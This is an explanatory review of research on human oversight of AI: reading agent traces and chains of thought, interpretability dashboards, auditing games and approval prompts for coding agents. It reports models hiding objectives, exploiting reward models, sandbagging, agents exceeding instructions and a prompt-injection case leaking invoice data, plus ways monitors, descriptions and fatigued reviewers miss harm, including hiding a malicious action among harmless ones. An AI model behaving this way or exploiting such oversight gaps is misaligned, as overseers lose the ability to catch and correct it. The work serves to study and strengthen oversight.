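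Nine of the twelve people given the refund defect fixed it, making it the easiest of the six. Only one of twelve fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes. The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Average confidence was 4.50 on the refund task and 4.08 on the timetable task, so people hardly noticed the difference in difficulty.

After seeing the results of their first three tasks, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but more of those checks concerned a specific requirement (63% of tasks, up from 50%). Practice could explain some of the improvement. Feedback did not make them significantly less confident.

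### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that seeing the agent fail prompted participants to check its next piece of work more closely, and that a single success was enough to undo this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between.

The second figure, 9%, comes from only six people and is oddly low. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if extra vigilance had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about that level. Differences between the tasks or chance probably contributed, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The two groups add up to 13 fixed defects out of 35, but the overall rate of 40% for silent defects after a failure implies 14, and one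 more fix would double the 9%. The result is a reason to test whether vigilance fades, but teams should not use it to time their reminders.

### Checking a model's written reasoning

Many traces also include a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. Reviewers can use it to check whether the model's argument holds, or they can read it as an account of what produced the answer, though there is better evidence for the first use.

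In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed each of 125 students ten short solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. In the graph format, boxes held the quantities and arrows showed how each followed from the others. The interactive formats also had a problem summary and matching colours for each quantity.

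| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy, but they did not differ significantly from one another in how well students judged solutions. The differences in time were not significant either. A team could therefore get much of the benefit by separating the steps and keeping a summary of the problem visible, without drawing a graph.

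Nine in ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, above the average for every format. The study measures how well people catch errors but provides almost no evidence about false alarms. The results for locating the wrong step are more convincing, because assuming that a solution is wrong does not help a student find the error. However, the solutions had only four to seven steps, while a reasoning model may write hundreds.

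*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool for checking longer chains of reasoning. ReasonDiag splits the reasoning into sentences and records which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It shows suspected errors in red and draws arcs to the later steps they affect. For example, if a model wrongly states that the Hubble telescope was launched in 1992, the reviewer can follow the arc from that date to the calculation of the telescope's age.

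Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two problems and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors. The study had no comparison group and did not report how many errors participants found, so it measured how useful the tool seemed, not whether it improved detection. In a separate test on 13 chains, the detector found 80% of the wrong sentences on average, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. Many false alarms occurred because the detector treated one sound early step as an error and then marked the steps that depended on it. Reviewers would have to dismiss about two false alarms for every real error, and no one has tested how long they would keep checking the marked sentences.

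One participant used the tool to find an omission. A model had to identify the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977. It collected facts about one candidate, Roy White, then dropped him without comparing him with the other candidates. A sentence-by-sentence error check would miss the omission, because every sentence about White could be true.

### Why the reasoning may not explain the answer

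Reading a chain of thought as the cause of an answer is riskier. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which step in a piece of reasoning had influenced a later one, having determined the correct answers by changing the text and measuring the effect. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where most people agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

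*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how much a step in a model's reasoning changed the chance of its final answer. The researchers cut off the reasoning just before the step, let the model finish 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same with the step included. The difference between the two rates is the step's advantage. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which had no effect. Later it wrote a similar sentence, saying it might have misplaced point A, and the chance of its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the steps that mattered did better than a simple baseline but far from perfectly. The paper did not test people on this task.

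A model can also give a correct answer alongside invalid reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial mathematics problems so that software could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid chains had proper form and correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. Other models, trained on reasoning copied from unrelated problems, answered 82% of familiar problems correctly. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the experiment does not show what happened inside them.

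Reviewers often cannot see a model's original reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only summaries of it, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text.

A chain of thought is still useful as an argument, because reviewers can check its steps however the model arrived at them. To find out what an agent did, reviewers should prefer records that the agent did not write, such as the contents of a shopping cart, the changed files or the output of a test.

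### Organising the trace by requirement

The best-supported starting point is a list of what the task required and what the agent assumed, with each item linked to the relevant part of the trace. A list in order of time encourages reviewers to ask whether the steps look sensible. A list of requirements directs them to the result and leaves room for something that never happened, such as a search the agent did not make. For the aquarium task, the top of the screen might look like this:

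| Item | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily price for a five-year-old | Not found; the agent estimated it | None |
| Prices for Washington residents | Not checked; the agent assumed the family lives elsewhere | None |
| Daily price for adults | Agent reports finding it; price varies by date | Screenshot 6 |
| Cost of annual passes | Matches the aquarium's price page | Screenshot 4 |

Open items come first, since people may stop reading after seeing several good results. The third row separates the agent's report from a check by someone or something else. Only the fourth row qualifies for a tick. On a coding task, the same list could include "Refunds reduce the total: no test covers this", so the reviewer would know which test to write.

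This design goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The final Microsoft interface already listed requirements and assumptions and marked some requirements as unknown, yet participants caught no more errors with it. It also put ticks next to the agent's own claims, and no study has tested whether removing those ticks would help. The list can also be incomplete. The researchers wrote theirs by hand, but a working product would need a model to write it, and that model could miss the same requirement the agent missed. Reviewers should be able to add requirements and correct assumptions, as several participants asked to do.

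A team can test its version by planting two kinds of error: a requirement that the agent wrongly reports as met, and a requirement missing from the list. It should compare catch rates with those for the standard trace and ask reviewers how confident they are in each decision. If reviewers catch no more errors than with the standard trace but are more confident when they miss one, the team should remove the ticks first.

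## Dashboards for inspecting a model

A trace covers one piece of work, but someone deciding whether to release a model has to judge how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. They may study the model through a dashboard of charts and descriptions of its inner workings. A good dashboard can point them to a fault they couldn't see in any single output, but a full and polished one can also make people think they understand a bad model better than they do.

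### Feature-importance charts

For models that use tables of data, the usual display is a feature-importance chart, which shows how much each column contributed to a prediction. SHAP, a common method, divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the columns. Suppose a model gives law graduates a 90% chance of passing the bar exam on average, but gives one graduate 70%. The chart might show −15 points for class rank, −8 for an entrance test and +3 for family income, which add up to the 20-point drop. The chart describes only the model's calculation, so it is not evidence that family income helps people pass or that the model is right about this graduate.

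Even the intended users misread such charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to learn how they used SHAP and a tool for generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each column. The data scientists overtrusted and misused both tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

More recently, *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested whether extra material can win support for a model that deserves none. Its model predicted bar exam results with a single rule, that Black men fail and everyone else passes. The model was 93.7% accurate on historical data because most candidates had passed, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

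The researchers showed 83 online participants eight candidates each, along with the model's predictions, and asked whether each candidate would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of that plus histograms of the candidate's scores and three similar candidates. Everything on the screen was correct, but none of it showed which columns the model used. The similar candidates were shown with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide the rule.

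| | Profile and prediction | With accuracy statistics | With everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% (both groups together) | 69.5% (both groups together) | 82.6% |
| Trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Rated it fair across races (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

People who saw everything also followed the model more often when it was wrong (89.3% of errors, against 75.3% in the other groups). Of those who saw the least, 12 of 28 mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

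The results support a narrower claim than Correll and colleagues' conclusion that more explanatory material produces more unwarranted trust. Accuracy statistics alone did not significantly raise agreement or trust, so either the effect came mostly from the histograms and similar candidates or it requires a large amount of material. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. The participants were also laypeople who saw only eight cases. Still, the experiment shows how a dashboard can mislead people even when all its numbers are correct. A table of pass predictions by race and gender would have revealed this model's fault in one row, so a designer should start with the faults that users need to rule out and add a chart only if one of those faults would change how it looks.

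### How a feature page is built

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike named columns in a dataset, which a dashboard can chart directly, individual activations rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few recurring patterns, which researchers call features.

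Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe SAEfarer, a dashboard for models that sort texts into categories. In their example, the model sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. It has 768 activations per token at the chosen layer, and the autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active on any token. In symbols,

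activations ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₆₁₄₄d₆₁₄₄

where each d is a feature's fixed pattern of 768 numbers, each a is that feature's activation strength on the token, and b is a constant offset. All but eight of the strengths are zero. Training adjusts the patterns until the sum comes as close as possible to the original activations. It does not give the features names or ensure that each one matches a single human idea.

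The dashboard then needs a page for each feature:

1. The software runs a large set of texts through the model and the autoencoder and records the strength of every feature on every token.
2. For each feature, it selects the texts with the highest strengths and shows a few words around the strongest token.
3. A person or a language model reads these top examples and writes a label, such as "sports statistics". (SAEfarer leaves this step to the user.)
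4. The software adds charts. SAEfarer shows how often the feature is active, which categories the model predicts at each strength, and how often those predictions are right.

6,144 pages are too many to read, so SAEfarer ranks the features. For instance, a user who wants to know why the model mistakes technology articles for business articles can sort features by how often that mistake occurs among the articles that activate them. The top-ranked features suggest what the misclassified articles have in common. A feature that is active on only a few articles could reach the top by chance, so the activation rate should appear beside the error rate, as it does in SAEfarer.

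### How a label misleads

A label written from a feature's top examples describes what the feature responds to most strongly, but the feature may also respond to much more. The figures below are invented for a feature labelled "sports statistics".

| Activation strength | Share of active tokens | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 2% | Batting averages, goals per match |
| 4–8 | 18% | Election results, share prices |
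| 0–4 | 80% | Any number in a list |

A developer finds this feature active on a business article that the model classified as "sports". From the feature's label, the developer concludes that the model mistook the company's earnings for match results and starts to rewrite the sports training data. In fact, the feature was only responding to a list of numbers. Examples sampled from every range of activation strength would have shown this, but pages often show the strongest ones by default. Short snippets also leave out earlier words that affect a token's activations, so a user who copies a snippet from SAEfarer into its test box may get a different strength from the one on the page.

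Even an accurate label only describes when a feature is active, which doesn't establish that the model uses the feature to produce its output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". An autoencoder produced features that were strongly active for particular names. Switching one off lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73, so the features did contribute. But with fifteen switched off at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of test sentences.

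The features that responded most exclusively to one name, which would look most convincing on a dashboard, tended to have less effect on the output (a correlation of −0.56). When Munigety changed the wording of the sentences, the features activated in the same way but affected the output less. The evidence comes from one small model and one narrow task, so the numbers will not carry over to a modern model. A dashboard for a modern model can still use the method, showing the examples that activate a feature alongside what happens to the output when that feature is switched off.

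### Descriptions of activations in words

Other tools skip the features and describe a whole list of activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" A natural language autoencoder writes a description without being asked anything specific. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such autoencoders on three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each consists of two networks that begin as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns activations into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

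fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations.

Descriptions of a model's activations have helped developers find faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The outputs showed only that the model switched languages, but the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before any obvious clue such as the word "vodka" in the prompt. These early mentions made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

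The same descriptions also contain made-up details. Those for the opening line of a poem about a carrot quoted an introductory sentence that was not in the prompt, and those for a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce it. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The fluent style does not indicate accuracy, because the verbaliser learned it before the main training, from summaries that another Claude model had written.

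The wording of a question can also suggest an answer to an activation oracle. When asked about a model's response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question shifted the oracles' test scores by up to 10% in either direction. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a short text several tools could recover from the activations at its last token. On activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an activation oracle answered 99.9% of the questions but scored only 0.42 out of 1 for correctness. An overseer who relied on it would rarely see "don't know", although that would often have been the better answer. The paper's own method first reconstructs the text and then answers from the reconstruction, which the user can inspect. It scored 0.61 with the same Llama model doing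 the decoding.

### What a reconstruction score can establish

A high reconstruction score shows that the description carries information about the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked that this information was not in some hidden code, and found that paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly. They then used descriptions to change what Claude wrote when completing a couplet whose second line usually ended in "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. Claude switched to the new rhyme about half the time, which shows that the description had captured something the model was using.

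None of this shows that a reader will learn the truth, and Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can show it. For example, a verbaliser might write "Spanish" whenever the activations indicate Russian, and "Russian" whenever they indicate Spanish. If the reconstructor has learned to reverse the swap, it recovers the activations exactly as well as it would without the swap, so the score does not change, but a human reader gets the wrong language every time. Translating the text into French would not expose the swap either, because "espagnol" can stand for Russian as easily as "Spanish" can.

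Denamganaï then measured whether descriptions help tell a true account of a conversation from false accounts that differ in one or two details. The readers were automated monitors, not people, and the models under study were Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, both far smaller than Claude. Since some false accounts can be spotted without any evidence, the score is a gain over what a monitor achieves with descriptions shuffled between conversations:

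gain = (score − shuffled score) / (perfect score − shuffled score)

If the shuffled score were 0.50 and the perfect score 1, for example, a gain of 12% would mean a score of 0.56.

| What the language model judge read | Gain on closely matched accounts |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |
| Natural language autoencoder's description | 12% for Qwen, about 25% for Gemma |
| Activation oracle's answer | 19% |
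| Logit lens (a list of the words closest to the activations) | At most 7% |

Monitors could use the descriptions to identify which conversation an account belonged to, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen, but they usually could not use them to reject a wrong detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar difference between themes and specifics. Denamganaï attributes the difference to training, which rewards a description for fitting the activations it describes but never for ruling out similar, incorrect alternatives.

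Overseers can read a conversation to learn what it contained, so the tools would be more valuable for facts that the conversation does not settle. Another test examined whether they could show that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe, a simple formula trained to detect one property from activations, detected the hint's influence, but the tools' descriptions never mentioned the hint. A team that knows what it is looking for may therefore do better with a probe, though it would miss anything it did not think to train one for.

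### Auditors hunting for hidden faults

Some of the most direct evidence about people comes from auditing games, in which one group builds a fault into a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. Its training data included documents about an invented research paper that listed 52 such flaws, and it learned to exploit most of them. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

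The successful teams used sparse autoencoders among other tools, but it is unclear how much the autoencoders helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point to later work in which AI agents repeated the audit. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the faulty model and failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may have been an elaborate way to search the training data for incriminating text, and an auditor could also search that data directly.

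In their own version of the audit, which also used AI agents as auditors, sparse autoencoders trained on generic text did not reliably help. Natural language autoencoders allowed agents to find the root cause without any training data, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. The autoencoders' descriptions raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the documents about the invented paper, simple search did well and the descriptions added nothing. The researchers had also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. They had a reasonable case for the change, but it favours tools that supply such evidence.

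Human auditors did badly in a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Three or four people tried to find which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes trained to detect deception.

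| | Two sandbagging models | Three harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Called sandbagging | 1 | 3 |
| Called harmless | 1 | 0 |

The auditors caught one of the two models that were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and wrongly flagged all three that were not. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the second sandbagger because its test scores rose sharply after training on a single correct example. They still classified only two of the five models correctly.

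The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to the harmless models' double negatives, and the auditors found the readings hard to interpret, calibrate and validate. The auditors had contradictory evidence from several tools and no good way to decide which to believe. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. The autoencoders showed some promise, but the researchers found no strong evidence that they would have changed the result. The game shows that such an audit can fail, but it had only one team of auditors and a red team that was trying to fool them, so it can't be used to estimate how often such audits fail.

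In a smaller study, Kerrigan and colleagues gave SAEfarer to five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders and let each explore the news model for 30 minutes. The students liked the error rankings but asked to see whole articles, because they could not tell from a snippet whether the model had made a mistake or the article was mislabeled in the dataset. Some features had no clear meaning, and one student said the quality of the autoencoder would limit the tool. The study collected opinions and did not check whether the students' conclusions about the model were right.

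Neither the human audits nor the SAEfarer pilot randomly assigned people to work with or without the tool, so the evidence that these tools improve human oversight is indirect. The Russian example shows that a description can contain a useful clue, and the audits by AI agents suggest that a reader can sometimes use such clues to find the cause. People may have less patience than an agent for reading hundreds of partly false descriptions, or they may be better at noticing when a clue makes no sense. The trust junk experiment is a reason not to rely on users' own ratings of how helpful the dashboard was.

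### From dashboard to monitor

Until such comparisons are available, the safest way to use these tools is to generate hypotheses and then test them by other means. The layout can encourage this. A description of activations should appear beside the text the model was reading, so that users can spot invented quotations. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens can come first, and names and numbers that appear only once can be labelled "often wrong". Each hypothesis should have a field for an independent check, such as changing the prompt, searching the training data or switching off a feature, and should stay marked as open until someone fills in that field.

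Developers nonetheless want to use a model's internals for routine monitoring as well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks fully to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason for Anthropic's shift is that newer models can solve more of a problem without writing down the steps, which makes their reasoning traces less informative. According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly.

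Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show how a monitor that relied on descriptions of a model's activations could miss a problem. To detect signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test as a test, they read descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found such signs in more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those ten the model had never written that it was being tested. But in a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed fewer signs than the model's own written words. Even descriptions of tokens right next to a sentence about being tested did not mention the test. Overseers therefore have good reason to investigate when a description is worrying, but they should not end an investigation just because the descriptions show no sign of a problem.

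## Prompts that ask a person to approve an action

An approval gate pauses an agent before it takes an action, such as deleting a folder, and shows the action to a person, who approves or rejects it. The person needs to answer within seconds, whereas an investigation of a model's internals can take weeks. Unlike a trace read afterwards, a gate can prevent harm, but only if the person notices the harmful request among dozens of routine ones.

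### What triggers a prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical example. In its Manual mode, users must approve most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The agent can read files in its working folder without approval. Users can turn off most approval prompts, but by default even the most permissive mode requires approval for a command that would delete critical folders.

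Developers say they pay more attention to riskier requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. 76.6% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator access. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their care in such surveys, so observing what they approve gives better evidence.

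### One dangerous command per session

In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

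Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier that replaces human approval in Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something harmful. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent has to find a safer approach or ask the user.

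The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the testers is

0.136 ± 1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053) = 0.136 ± 0.021

or about 12% to 16%. The same calculation gives 87% to 91% for the classifier, although that interval is too narrow if many testers saw the same command. Chance cannot explain a gap this large, but the intervals do not cover the possibility that testers behave differently from developers at work.

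Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked 6. The other two cells follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. Under these conditions, a person would have been a poor backup for the classifier, because testers blocked only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

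Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop may be due to fatigue, but it may also arise because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue is not the whole problem, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

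An earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions when Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, so the classifier does not seem to have reached 89% by blocking nearly everything. The study of testers does not report how often people blocked harmless actions, so it does not show whether their mistakes came from poor judgement or a habit of clicking yes.

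### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through reflexively. The swapped commands support that reading, but the approval rate alone does not. If a share p of the proposed actions is harmful, then

share approved = 1 − pH − (1 − p)F

where H is the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that reviewers refuse 3% of the harmless ones. A reviewer who catches every harmful action approves 96.9% of prompts, and a reviewer who catches none approves 97.0%. When harm is rare, careful and careless reviewers have almost the same approval rate.

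Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, but they may do so because they prefer a different approach, not because they see danger. The contrast with commands suggests that users read plans more closely, but not that they catch more harm in them.

Settings files give stronger evidence that people avoid approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic puts the share with a rule for an interpreter such as Python at 43%. Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files just as a shell command can. Another 5% allowed every shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

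Some of these users may have good reasons, such as working on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" button makes an approval permanent even if the user clicked it out of fatigue.

### Whether the classifier should replace the person

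Anthropic concluded that auto mode is safer than how a typical user handles approval prompts, and in August 2026 it began making auto mode the default. The reasoning behind this conclusion has some weak points.

The testers were not working in their own codebases, so nothing of theirs was at risk. A developer whose customers' data was at risk might have read the command more carefully, although people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. In response, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged, scoring how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

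That comparison is closer to real work, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different tasks. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose the pipeline flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. At the reported rates, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would no longer look safer.

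Anthropic also sells the product, and its customers get more use from an agent that runs for hours without interruption. It therefore points to outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks on the classifier, and the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it against them. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads) ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards, so the classifier had very little room to improve the result. Neither test included human reviewers. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour but notes the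 11% of commands that the classifier let through and asks for more independent confirmation.

The classifier's mistakes are the best argument for keeping a person involved, because it has to infer what the user meant, which the user already knows. Anthropic tested the earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The classifier let 17% through, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it could take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

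Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its study is good evidence that a stream of routine prompts gives little protection, but much weaker evidence about a rare prompt for a serious action in the reviewer's own project, because nobody in the study faced one.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

If attention runs out, a gate that asks about more actions can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked out this possibility in a mathematical model. It is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, not a study of people. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far:

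r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of C reviews. Each further review lowers the probability of catching a problem by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

In an invented example, a reviewer has a capacity of 25 on a day with 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous. The dangerous actions are spread evenly through whatever the reviewer sees. A screening program decides which actions to send to the reviewer and lets the rest run.

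| Actions escalated | Dangerous ones among them | Reviewer catches | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

Escalating everything is worse than escalating 40 actions, because the other 60 requests are mostly harmless and take the reviewer's attention away from the dangerous ones. But the benefit depends on how well the screening program identifies dangerous actions, and a team with a poor program would do better to escalate everything. If the program picked 40 actions at random, only about 4 would be dangerous. The reviewer would catch 3.6 of them, and 6.4 dangerous actions would run.

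Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions, many chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the safest setting escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a gate that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A gate that escalated 26% never let it through until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

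The exact figures depend on assumptions that nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The model's reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on. The model's reviewer also never recovers after a break, so the model can't help plan shifts or rotation. It does establish that counting escalations is a poor way to measure safety.

### Showing the consequence instead of the command

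Even a reviewer who isn't tired cannot judge an action if the prompt leaves out the relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and attributes 105 partly to problems with user review. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For instance, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

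Sometimes even the full command is not enough to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and fills report.csv, the file meant for the auditor, with raw rows from the invoices. It then asks for approval to send the file. The recipient and file name are both fine, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

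Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four prompts. Two of the prompts contained the same facts. One listed events in the order they happened, while the other stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
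|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log and the user's original limits | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence, with linked evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

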